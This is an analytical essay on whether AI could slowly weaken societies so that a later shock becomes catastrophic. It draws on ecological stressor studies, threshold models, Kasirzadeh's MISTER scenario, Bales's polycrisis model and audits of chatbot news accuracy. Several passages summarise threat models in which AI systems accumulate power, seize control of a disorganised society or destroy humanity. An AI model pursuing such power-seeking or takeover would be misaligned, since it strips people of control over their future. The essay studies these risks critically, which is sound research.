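The last column connects the two models by giving v, the share of shocks big enough to tip the society. It rests on an invented assumption that small shocks are more common than large ones, with the share exceeding a given push equal to 20^(−push). The tripling of v from 5 to 15 percent would then correspond to a press of about 0.22. Equal increases in the press have unequal effects on v, with the first 0.15 adding about 5 percentage points and the next 0.15 adding about 16.

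While the push needed falls by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45, the resting state moves only from −1.00 to −0.79, a small part of the distance to collapse. The society still looks much as it did. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, gives the example of a bridge that stands for years while erosion goes on undetected, until an earthquake destroys it. Measuring how well a system works in quiet times is therefore a poor way to find out how close it is to the rim. (Small disturbances reveal more, because recovery from them slows down as the rim approaches, which is the basis of most proposed early-warning signals.)

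Recovery is harder than collapse in this model. With a at 0.3, the collapsed state is at about 1.13, and getting back over the rim takes a push of about 1.46 in the other direction, more than three times the push that caused the collapse. Removing the press isn't enough by itself, because the society remains collapsed, at +1, when a returns to 0.

The threshold also produces synergy easily. A push of 0.6 does no lasting harm when a is 0, and a press of 0.3 without a push causes only mild decline, but together they cause a collapse. That doesn't show that a press has any special relation to a pulse, since two simultaneous pushes of 0.6 would also tip a society under no press. Orr and colleagues point out that in ecological experiments, if harm does not grow in proportion to stress, even a double dose of one stressor will differ from the sum of two single doses. A synergy found in an experiment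 may therefore come from the shape of the response.

### What the threshold model leaves out

A single number can't describe a society's condition, because banks may work well while hospitals fail. Sobkowicz uses several coupled quantities for science alone, including its capacity to check results and the public's trust in it. Sobkowicz also borrows from engineering the idea that a network fails at its weakest link. A shock aimed at that link could do damage that the system's average condition would not predict.

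In the equation, a also stays the same whatever the shocks do, but the response to a shock can itself become a press. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates this with 400 linked nodes, each standing for something like a family line. The nodes are labourers who produce energy from a resource that occasionally runs short. Whenever production falls below what the society needs, one labourer becomes an administrator, who produces nothing but makes the labourers linked to him more productive. Early appointments raise total production, but later administrators have fewer unsupervised labourers left to help, so each appointment loses more production than it adds. This causes more shortages and more appointments until almost nobody is producing anything. The society's sensible reactions to shocks create the press, so no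 outside press is needed.

The equation also doesn't allow for people seeing trouble coming and reducing a. It assumes that there is a second stable state, but real systems may get steadily worse under stress without crossing a threshold. *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario* found that a second stressor can make a system reach a threshold sooner, in a study of nutrient enrichment combined with saltwater intrusion. But it also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis of many studies) that found no general thresholds in data on ecological responses to global change. It criticizes the meta-analysis for considering only one environmental gradient at a time. If thresholds are rare in ecosystems, where researchers can manipulate the stress and repeat the trial, it would be rash to assume one for a whole society.

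The threshold model illustrates how slow weakening could stay hidden and then matter a great deal, but it is not evidence that any country is in this position.

### How often stresses combine synergistically

Ecologists have tested thousands of pairs of stressors, usually by applying each alone, both together, and neither. Synergy is not the rule among living systems, so these experiments don't give us a reason to expect it in societies.

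*Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 171 studies from seas and coasts. The joint effect was synergistic in 36 percent of them, antagonistic in 38 percent and additive in 26 percent. In fresh water, *Net effects of multiple stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Jackson, Loewen and colleagues, 2016) found that 28 percent of joint effects were synergistic, 41 percent antagonistic and 16 percent additive. The remaining 15 percent were reversals, in which two stressors together push the system in the opposite direction to what their separate effects predict.

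These percentages depend on how the reviewers counted. Averaged across all the marine studies, the interaction was synergistic, even though antagonism was slightly more common in individual studies. Jackson and colleagues counted a result as additive whenever its margin of error included the exact sum, so a small, noisy experiment is likely to be classed as additive whatever the stressors really do. It also isn't clear what synergy means when two stressors have opposite effects. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, criticise Crain and colleagues for counting such cases as synergistic only if the joint result was worse than the sum.

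One large synthesis does find that synergy is the most common outcome. *Quantifying synergistic interactions* (Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg, 2023) analysed deaths among insects and other arthropods in 1,064 combinations of a chemical and a parasite. It used the multiplicative baseline, which for deaths is easier to exceed than the sum. Synergy was also stronger where more than 10 percent of the untreated animals died, or where the stressors did little harm separately. The high death rate among untreated animals may mean that some were already in poor condition, which would fit the press-pulse idea, or only that the experiments were badly run.

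Real societies rarely face only two stresses. When experimenters in the marine studies added a third stressor, the interaction changed significantly in two thirds of cases and the number of synergies doubled. *Meta-analysis using new methods for three-stressor combinations reveal*, a later reanalysis of 151 such combinations, separated the overall result from the part that appears only when all three stressors are present. The overall result was most often antagonistic, but the three-way part was most often synergistic. Studies of pairs may therefore miss some synergy, though apparently not enough to make it the usual outcome.

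A second stress can still add harm when the interaction is antagonistic. If a press alone kills 30 people, a pulse alone kills 40, and the two together kill 50, the combination is still worse than either alone. But the pulse adds only 20 deaths to those from the press, half as many as it would cause in a healthy population, and that reduction would contradict the claim about AI.

We can probably conclude little from these experiments about slow erosion followed by a sudden shock. Orr and colleagues reviewed the design of 2,396 freshwater experiments and found that 40 percent lasted less than a week and only 1.5 percent lasted more than a year. Most (77 percent) used a single species, only 11 percent applied the stressors one after the other, and only 7 percent measured recovery once a stressor was gone. Timing can change the result. In simulations of seagrass under two stressors, reported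 in *Interactive effects of multiple stressors vary with consumer interactions*, the same biological processes produced synergy, antagonism or a plain sum depending on the starting conditions, how long the experiment ran and how the stressors changed over time.

The meta-analyses rule out a general presumption that stresses multiply each other's harm, but they provide very little evidence on whether a long press makes a later pulse worse.

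### Experiments with a press and a pulse

A few studies come closer to that question. In *Aquatic ecosystem responds differently to press and pulse nutrient disturbances*, small artificial ecosystems became less resistant to sudden doses of nutrients as phosphorus built up in the water. Each dose left some nutrients behind, so the series of pulses gradually became a press. In Stelzer and colleagues' lake water, repeated pulses also reduced the ability to recover, but enrichment did not. By the end, some containers at every level of enrichment failed to recover.

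The best evidence outside the laboratory that a press can worsen a pulse comes from coral reefs. When the sea stays unusually warm, corals expel the algae they live on (bleaching), and many then die. In *Local conditions magnify coral loss after marine heatwaves*, Donovan, Burkepile and colleagues (2021) followed 223 sites around the world for a year after bleaching. Reefs where seaweed already covered much of the bottom lost more coral, and the difference grew with the heat. At the same moderate level of heat stress, coral mortality was ten times higher on reefs with more seaweed. Where seaweed covered less than 5 percent of the bottom, few corals died even after severe heat.

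Seaweed could do this by leaking organic carbon, which can starve corals of oxygen, and by favouring harmful bacteria. It also spreads where fishing has removed the animals that graze on it or where sewage and fertiliser have added nutrients to the water, so it may partly be a marker for those other stresses. The study could not separate these causes. It also accepted an interaction if the 80 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 80 percent probability, given the model) excluded zero, which is a fairly lenient standard. According to the study, extreme heatwaves will probably overwhelm any benefit from local protection, much as the Chicxulub impact may have made the prior health of ecosystems irrelevant.

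On reefs in Kenya, by contrast, Darling and colleagues (2010) found that the combined effects of fishing, a press, and bleaching were additive or antagonistic, not synergistic.

### How a press can harden a system

A press can also leave a system better able to survive a pulse, for example by removing the members that the pulse would have killed. *Rethinking Ecosystem Resilience in the Face of Climate Change* argues that this happens on coral reefs. Pollution and fishing kill off the sensitive species, and if the species that tolerate those stresses also tolerate heat, the degraded reef loses less in a heatwave. In the threshold model, its tipping point has moved further away. Protecting the reef from fishing and pollution would then bring the sensitive species back and make the reef less resilient to warming.

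A press can also force the survivors to adapt. Bell, Fugère and colleagues (2019), in *Trophic structure modulates community rescue following acidification*, tested this in 96 outdoor tanks in Quebec, each holding about a thousand litres of water and pond life. For seven weeks they held the tanks at four levels of acidity, from the lake's natural pH of 8.5 down to pH 4. Then they acidified all of them to pH 3, which would kill the original community. About 98 percent of the algae disappeared, but the loss was smaller in the tanks that had already been at pH 4.

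The tiny crustaceans that eat the algae fared much worse. They had almost vanished from the pH 4 tanks during the first seven weeks, and after the second acidification they collapsed in every tank and never recovered. With nothing grazing on them, the algae multiplied about twentyfold, even in tanks with no earlier acid treatment. By the end, the amount of algae was similar to that in untreated tanks. A researcher who measured only algae would have concluded that these communities had survived the shock, although the grazers were gone.

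Jackson and colleagues suggest that something similar explains part of the antagonism in their data. The effects of two stressors on species diversity tended to add up, but their combined effect on growth, survival and abundance was less than the sum of their separate effects. The tolerant species that remained could often fill the roles of those that were lost. A newspaper that closes its investigative desk but still publishes every day is a similar case.

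Hardening seems to work best when the press resembles the pulse. The acid tanks were first exposed to a milder form of the same acid. In *Disturbance history can increase functional stability*, lake bacteria exposed to weekly spells of heat gradually became better at resisting and recovering from them. They may also have become better at coping with a new kind of disturbance, but the authors think this probably depends on how similar the two stresses are. Hardening may also depend on how many species in a community have adapted. In the antibiotic experiment in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics and environmental detoxification jointly shape bacterial community response*, communities changed much less under a strong dose if all their species had a history of resistance. When only one species did, the community was disrupted about as clearly as one with no such history.

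The evidence from reefs is hard to reconcile. Donovan and colleagues found that local stress increases coral loss, contrary to what the hardening argument predicts. But *Evaluating the predictive capacity of coral reef resilience assessments* reports that reefs with signs of degradation recovered better than more pristine ones, and that a standard way of scoring reefs for resilience predicted their performance poorly. Both findings could be right if degraded reefs lose more coral in the first year and then regrow faster, since tough, weedy survivors readily fill empty space. *Increased resilience and a regime shift reversal through repeat mass coral bleaching* describes a reef system that became more resilient after repeated bleaching, but calls it a rare example.

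For societies, hardening may be a stronger objection to the claim about AI when the press resembles the pulse. Daily fraud attempts with cloned voices could teach banks and families to call back before sending money, and that habit would still help in a much larger attack of the same kind. Hardening is therefore a plausible reason to doubt that exposure to AI-made deception leaves people more vulnerable to it. It is a weak reason to doubt the harm from losing skilled staff, because failing to replace its epidemiologists gives a health agency no practice at handling a pandemic.

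## The argument about AI, premise by premise

For AI to play the part that volcanic eruptions play in the press-pulse model, four things have to be true:

1. AI lastingly weakens the general capacity of societies to respond to emergencies.
2. A severe shock is likely to arrive while they are weakened.
3. Weakened societies suffer disproportionately from such a shock.
4. The combined harm can reach a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.

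The next four sections test the first three premises. Two sections examine whether AI weakens information, institutions and skills, one examines where a shock could come from, and one examines whether weakened societies suffer more. The last part of this section covers the fourth premise.

The first three premises alone are reason to expect worse disasters, possibly including a global catastrophe. The fourth matters only for existential catastrophe. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI weakens societies in this way, and a 60 percent chance of a severe shock in the decades that follow. As in the earlier table, the shock becomes a global catastrophe 5 percent of the time in intact societies and 15 percent of the time in weakened ones. The erosion then adds 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.05), or 3 percentage points, to the chance of a global catastrophe.

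Now suppose that humanity has a 2 percent chance of never recovering from a catastrophe that strikes intact societies, and a 5 percent chance if it strikes weakened ones. The added chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.15 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.02), or about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who rejects the fourth premise would reject this estimate but could still accept the 3-point increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

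The word "lastingly" links the first two premises. If the chance of a severe shock is 2 percent each year, the chance of at least one shock is 33 percent during a weakness that lasts twenty years, but only 10 percent during one that lasts five. How fast societies repair themselves therefore matters a great deal, even if AI doesn't affect how often shocks occur.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect one another. She follows a disturbance through four stages. It starts somewhere in a network, spreads along the connections, grows through cascades and feedback loops, and pushes the whole network over a threshold.

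She applies this to three subsystems of the world. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In the military, AI affects the balance of power between states and the kinds of technology they develop. Changes in each subsystem affect the other two.

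Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to design pathogens. Criminals have hijacked household devices and linked them into networks that carry out attacks on power grids, each slightly more sophisticated than the last.

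Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have deepened social divisions, which now hamper efforts to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

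The slow part of this story fits the first premise well, but the sudden part fits the press-pulse claim less well. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile system, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is far from modest. It would be a disaster even for societies in excellent condition, so, like the asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous, it is a poor case for showing that earlier weakness mattered. Kasirzadeh would have to tell the story with and without the earlier decline to show how much of the harm the decline explains.

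The attack also results from the decline, much as the burst of gas at the end of the Permian came from eruptions that had already been stressing the planet. A natural pandemic would be a clearer example of a pulse, because it could arrive whether or not AI had weakened anything.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) asks whether AI could cause one severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. He assumes, without arguing for it, a future in which power remains spread among many human actors, change is slow enough for people to keep up (at least with the help of AI tools), and no AI agent has limitless goals that would lead it to conquer the world for resources. In this future, AI still becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research.

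These assumptions exclude a sudden takeover at the outset, though Bales allows that the harms he describes could later cause them to break down. He finished the paper in February 2025, when he judged language models' hacking and biology skills to be rudimentary. Models have become much stronger since then, which supports his worries about misuse but also makes it harder to assume that people can keep up.

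His argument has three steps, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

HARMS is the claim that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He illustrates the scale with the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

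INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some of them reduce a society's capacity to deal with the rest, and he describes four ways this could happen:

- **Unrest.** Bales draws on work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson. As inequality rises, more people try to join the elite than can succeed, and some of those who fail try to overthrow it with the support of the poor. The resulting conflict weakens the state.
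- **Exhaustion.** Dealing with AI-related harms uses up money, staff and attention. At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. A long series of disasters can also make people defeatist.
- **Insulated elites.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act may have the least reason to.
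- **Confusion.** Disinformation and very rapid change leave people ignorant of what is happening, or unable to agree on it.

Each of these would hamper the response to a natural pandemic as much as to an AI-assisted attack, so together they support the first and third premises. Exhaustion differs slightly from the others because its press consists of earlier shocks that left no time to recover.

Whether the whole is worse than the sum of its parts depends on how the parts are measured. Suppose disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm, cyberattacks alone would do 10, and the two together would do 30. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses always add up to the total if the analyst measures each loss in the world where both problems exist and counts nothing twice. In that world, the losses might be 12 and 18. The mistake is to add losses estimated as if each problem existed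 alone. If one agency studied only disinformation and another only cyberattacks, they would together report 20 units and miss a third of the harm.

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the interacting harms could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales describes three ways this could happen. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could push institutions into handing most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen targets. Or AI systems could seize control from a society too disorganised to stop them. None of these requires a separate shock. Bales mentions in a footnote that reduced capacity could leave the world more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, but he doesn't develop the idea. He therefore argues in some detail for the press but says very little about what happens when a pulse strikes.

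### Disempowerment spirals

Some writers on existential risk use "disempowerment spiral" to mean a feedback loop in which a threat reduces the ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, which makes its next crimes easier and gives it more money for bribes. A threat may damage only one part of response capacity, but the damage is usually broad enough to make unrelated threats more dangerous too.

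HIV is the clearest example. The virus destroys immune cells that the body needs to fight it, and without treatment the patient usually dies of some other infection that a healthy person would have survived. This matches the press-pulse claim more closely than the MISTER scenario does, because the fatal infections are ordinary and come from outside. A doctor can measure a patient's vulnerability before another infection arrives by counting immune cells in a blood sample, but no government has an equivalent test for a society's vulnerability.

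If AI did set off a spiral of this kind, the spiral would also help explain why the damage lasts. A society whose news sources and regulators have deteriorated will be slower to notice what AI is doing to them, so the erosion continues for longer and is more likely to coincide with a shock. The society may lose the ability to reverse the process well before the damage looks serious.

### Stresses and triggers

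In research on societies, the theory most similar to the press-pulse model is not specific to AI. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, propose that a global crisis arises when a sudden trigger hits a global system that slow stresses have been straining, and the two together knock it out of equilibrium. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, illustrate the terms with a bridge, where corrosion of the supports is a stress and a burst of extreme wind is a trigger. They also distinguish the bridge's vulnerability, which depends on how strong a wind it can withstand, from its exposure, which depends on how windy the place is.

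According to Mark and colleagues, the model of Lawrence and colleagues holds that stresses increase the potential impact of sudden shocks. This is a general form of the third premise. But if the model defines a crisis as what arises when a stress meets a trigger, it is as hard to refute as the widened press-pulse theory. To test the claim about AI, researchers would need to compare how similar shocks affect weakened and unweakened societies.

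The stress-trigger-crisis model adds an account of how trouble in one system reaches others. Lawrence and colleagues list three pathways: several systems can suffer from a common stress, a crisis in one can cause a crisis in another, or the systems can keep disturbing one another through feedbacks. AI could be an unusually widespread common stress, because newspapers, banks, hospitals and ministries are all adopting it at about the same time. If so, a shock that spread from banks to hospitals would hit both when they were already weakened.

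Mark and colleagues disagree with Lawrence and colleagues about when a crisis begins. Mark's group defines a crisis as the period of high and rising risk in which people must make urgent decisions, even if the worst never happens, as in the Cuban missile crisis. The group attributes much of the devastation of COVID-19 to poor decisions made during the pandemic. This view fits an argument about response capacity, since a stress that leaves hospitals and stockpiles untouched can still do great harm if it leads people to make poor decisions.

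### Decline without a shock, and shocks without a decline

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason would weaken if the state could live on taxes from AI companies instead. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI, and firms that profit from doing so can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the end, people can no longer influence what happens to them and may struggle to obtain even basic necessities.

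Gradual disempowerment and the press-pulse claim both describe slow harm from AI, but they have different implications for emergencies. Under gradual disempowerment, the economy may grow fast and the state may become extremely capable. Such a state could detect a new virus within days and distribute vaccines efficiently, as long as it still had some reason to protect its population. Evidence that people are losing influence therefore doesn't show that societies are becoming less able to handle shocks, and better emergency services wouldn't be a reason to worry less about disempowerment.

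The other extreme is a takeover by a superintelligent system so powerful that a society's prior condition makes no difference. Kasirzadeh describes this as a single cause that reaches every important system and that nothing can resist. Less overwhelming takeovers are a mixed case. Bales argues that a takeover requires less capable and less ambitious AI if institutions are already failing and AI systems already hold a lot of power. The takeover is then one of several possible pulses. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise observe that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

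This was part of Cappelen and colleagues' reply to Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, who had used Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise their work on how humanity might survive AI. One of their survival stories is a technical plateau, in which AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh objected that a plateau protects people only from decisive risks, since AI that has stopped improving can still weaken societies by being everywhere. They answered that their time horizon is long, so if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, the case would not count as a plateau. This keeps their classification consistent, but it also means that a halt in AI progress would not show that humanity was safe. Vredenburgh's point therefore still holds, and it matters for the press-pulse claim, which does not depend on superintelligence.

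*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a blog post from early 2025, describes a shock without a preceding decline. AI progress accelerates until, within six months to three years, the risks of war, misuse, power grabs and rogue AI all become serious at about the same time. Governments and companies act under pressure and fail to coordinate, and one of these risks leads to catastrophe. The institutions were never good enough for the situation, so they fail without first getting worse.

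### Would people react in time?

One objection is that people will notice the damage and repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance have developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. According to Mark and colleagues, critics of the polycrisis idea argue that crises often lead to new solutions and closer cooperation instead of reinforcing one another. Bales concedes that dramatic AI accidents might prompt regulation that also reduces other harms.

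Vredenburgh gives the best reply, with financial crises as the model case. Cappelen and colleagues argued that a visible accident is more likely than sophisticated argument to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh finds this persuasive for sudden risks but less so for some gradual ones, because a system may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules, and the banking system looked robust until the crisis began.

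Her example also gives some support to the other side. After the 2008 crisis, central banks widely used stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Societies can therefore learn to look for hidden weakness, although in this case they learned after the crash.

Vredenburgh also explains why caution may fail even when officials take it seriously. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. But one more hospital or ministry that adopts AI adds very little risk and often brings a real benefit, so the principle allows it, and allows the next thousand for the same reason. The danger becomes visible only when someone judges all the decisions together, which the principle doesn't require.

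Resistance to automation has a weak record. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good examples of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, though a New Jersey law inspired by worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that AI becomes harder to remove as more people use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that benefit from AI to use their growing wealth to fight any attempt to restrict it.

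How well the objection works probably depends on the kind of damage. If AI-written malware shuts down a hospital, there are victims, headlines and an inquiry. If a health agency doesn't replace its epidemiologists because software now writes the weekly report, nothing happens until an outbreak that the software can't interpret. Public reaction may therefore remove most of the damage that draws attention without fixing damage that goes unnoticed.

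Institutions can also fall behind while improving. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), between what AI systems can do and what institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. If a regulator doubles its staff while the number of systems it must inspect grows tenfold, it has more capacity but is less able to keep up. Neither quantity in the formula has an agreed unit, so it only helps to organise the question. The gap matters for AI-enabled attacks, which become more dangerous as AI advances. It matters much less for a natural virus or an earthquake, which is no more dangerous than before, so for these shocks the first premise requires an actual decline in response capacity.

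### Possible, but how likely?

A scenario such as MISTER shows at most that something could happen. Kasirzadeh says that the time axis of her diagram is illustrative and that the mathematical modelling remains to be done, but she sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair reply to people who take only sudden takeovers seriously, although it does not show how probable either hypothesis is. She responds to the complaint that the accumulative picture is too complex to predict by saying that the real world is complex too and that the solution is better monitoring. This is a sensible research programme, but until someone carries it out, almost any course of events short of collapse is compatible with the hypothesis.

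Bales compares his method to that of NASA engineers, who plan a mission by looking for failures plausible enough to deserve attention, without first proving that they will occur. The comparison justifies studying the risk but not treating it as large, because engineers can test a spacecraft's valves and estimate how often those valves fail, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI polycrisis.

Details can also mislead, because each one makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario needs seven steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 8 percent chance. The four-premise argument is less vulnerable to this problem than MISTER because it doesn't require a particular cyberattack or share of lost jobs. Many different declines and shocks would satisfy it.

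### The benefits left out

Bales says he will concentrate on how things could go wrong. He sets aside the possibility that AI helps defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers, along with the benefits of software that detects phishing or disinformation and of AI that makes governments more capable. He reasons that harmful effects will dominate in the scenarios where AI goes most severely wrong. That is almost true by definition, and focusing on those scenarios is a reasonable way to build a threat model. He acknowledges that a full evaluation would have to show that AI's benefits don't prevent the harms, which he thinks is plausible but doesn't argue for.

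The press-pulse claim depends on AI's net effect, so omitting the benefits is a serious problem. Even a long list of harms can't establish the first premise. Benefits and harms may also affect different parts of a country's response to a shock. A country could detect new viruses faster but lose public trust in the official who announces them, and the outcome would depend on which of the two limited its response. Only measurements of AI's effects on information and institutions can settle what the net effect is.

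### Would humanity fail to recover?

The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, citing COVID-19, which quickly grew from a regional problem into a global emergency. This is a good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread widely, and a worldwide collapse would leave no intact region to send help. But a widespread collapse need not last long. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because most economies were growing again the following year.

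Sienicki and Sienicki treat widespread institutional damage as only "the beginning of the argument", which must then explain why the surviving societies would permanently lose the ability to reorganise and rebuild. They set a demanding standard for showing this. Recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the return of today's states or technologies, and a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't show that it never will. Two catastrophes with the same death toll can have very different outcomes if one destroys knowledge and the means of cooperation and the other leaves them intact.

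Erosion could make recovery less likely through this last difference. A society can keep its engineers, equipment and knowledge and still be unable to bring them together where they are needed. Backup systems that look independent may rely on the same communications network and fail together. But Sienicki and Sienicki also note that local coordination may survive when wider coordination breaks down, and rebuilding would start with local groups.

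In the previous section's threshold model, a collapse outlasts the press, but recovery only takes a larger push than the collapse did. Survivors would have centuries to provide that push, so the model doesn't supply the missing step.

Repeated shocks would delay recovery but not prevent it, unless the population died out in the meantime or had used up something it needed to rebuild. Suppose rebuilding takes 100 years without a major shock, and every shock sends the survivors back to the start. If the chance of a shock is 1 percent a year, the average wait for a complete recovery is about 173 years. At 5 percent a year, it is about 3,400 years.

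The catastrophes that a press adds may be easier to recover from than average, because they come mainly from smaller shocks that an intact society would have survived. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the reverse case, in which an intervention prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes, so the remaining ones look worse on average although the total risk has fallen. A press could therefore raise the number of catastrophes considerably and the number of existential ones only slightly. But a press also damages the means of recovery, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

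The harm could more plausibly become permanent if someone took control of a broken society and kept it. Bales suggests that low state capacity could allow an authoritarian coup, and that AI-based surveillance and autonomous weapons could then give the new regime more control than any earlier dictatorship had. The survivors might have electricity, food and working hospitals, but no way to change who rules them. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of this kind as existential even if civilisation functions well materially.

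Past regimes needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could withdraw their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that because of this dependence, people kept some influence and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A regime could escape this dependence only if AI could replace nearly everyone it relies on. The existential version of the argument therefore depends heavily on how capable AI becomes, whereas the first three premises could be true even if AI never improved again.

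## How AI affects the information people rely on in a crisis

Suppose a chemical plant catches fire at night. People living nearby need to find out quickly whether the smoke is poisonous and whether to stay indoors or leave. A fake video that sends some of them the wrong way is a pulse. AI is a press on information only if, before the fire starts, it has already made it harder for these people to learn what is going on. To count as a press, an effect of AI has to meet three conditions:

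1. It lasts for years, because the damage persists or because AI keeps renewing it.
2. It reaches the channels people use in an emergency, such as official warnings, news outlets, search engines and chatbots.
3. Nothing quickly offsets it, such as people growing more careful or AI improving the same channel in another way.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary times, so applying it to emergencies takes some guesswork.

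### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent, and missing or misleading attributions in 31 percent, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

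A wrong fact matters more than a wrong attribution to someone near a fire. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 20 percent of the AI assistants' answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information. The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict. The assistants had also improved since a BBC study earlier that year, though the EBU warns against comparing the two results directly.

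A larger audit found a lower error rate, partly because it measured errors differently. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and split the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1 percent of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve from those pages did not address another 7.0 percent.

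Summaries appeared for 13.7 percent of the searches, so each contained about 13 claims on average. With 4.1 percent of claims conflicting with their sources, about 42 percent of summaries (1 − 0.959^13) would contain at least one conflict if conflicts occurred independently. They probably cluster, which would make the true share lower, but a small error rate per claim can still mean a large one per summary.

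For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. These faults would be more serious in an emergency, when evacuation zones and advice on drinking water can change within hours and differ between neighbouring districts.

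### Compared with what?

AI errors make people worse informed only if they would otherwise have found better information. The most useful comparison is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster NPR carried out with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

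*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) found that chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent). Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15 percent), meaning that the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. This comparison may overstate the chatbots' advantage, because one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have had more than its share of the failures. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries got most of the questions right, while Bing's got most of them wrong.

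An earlier NewsGuard audit found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year before, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. If all the remaining responses were corrections, those rose too, from 51 to 65 percent. It's hard to say whether users were better off, because people who get no answer will probably look elsewhere but may stop looking if they get a false one.

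On balance, the errors of AI assistants in ordinary times don't meet the third condition, because the search results they replace are no better and may be worse. Chatbots are also still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports an international survey in which 10 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent called them their main source. Google's AI summaries, however, reach more than 2 billion people who did not choose to use them.

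### The first hours of an emergency

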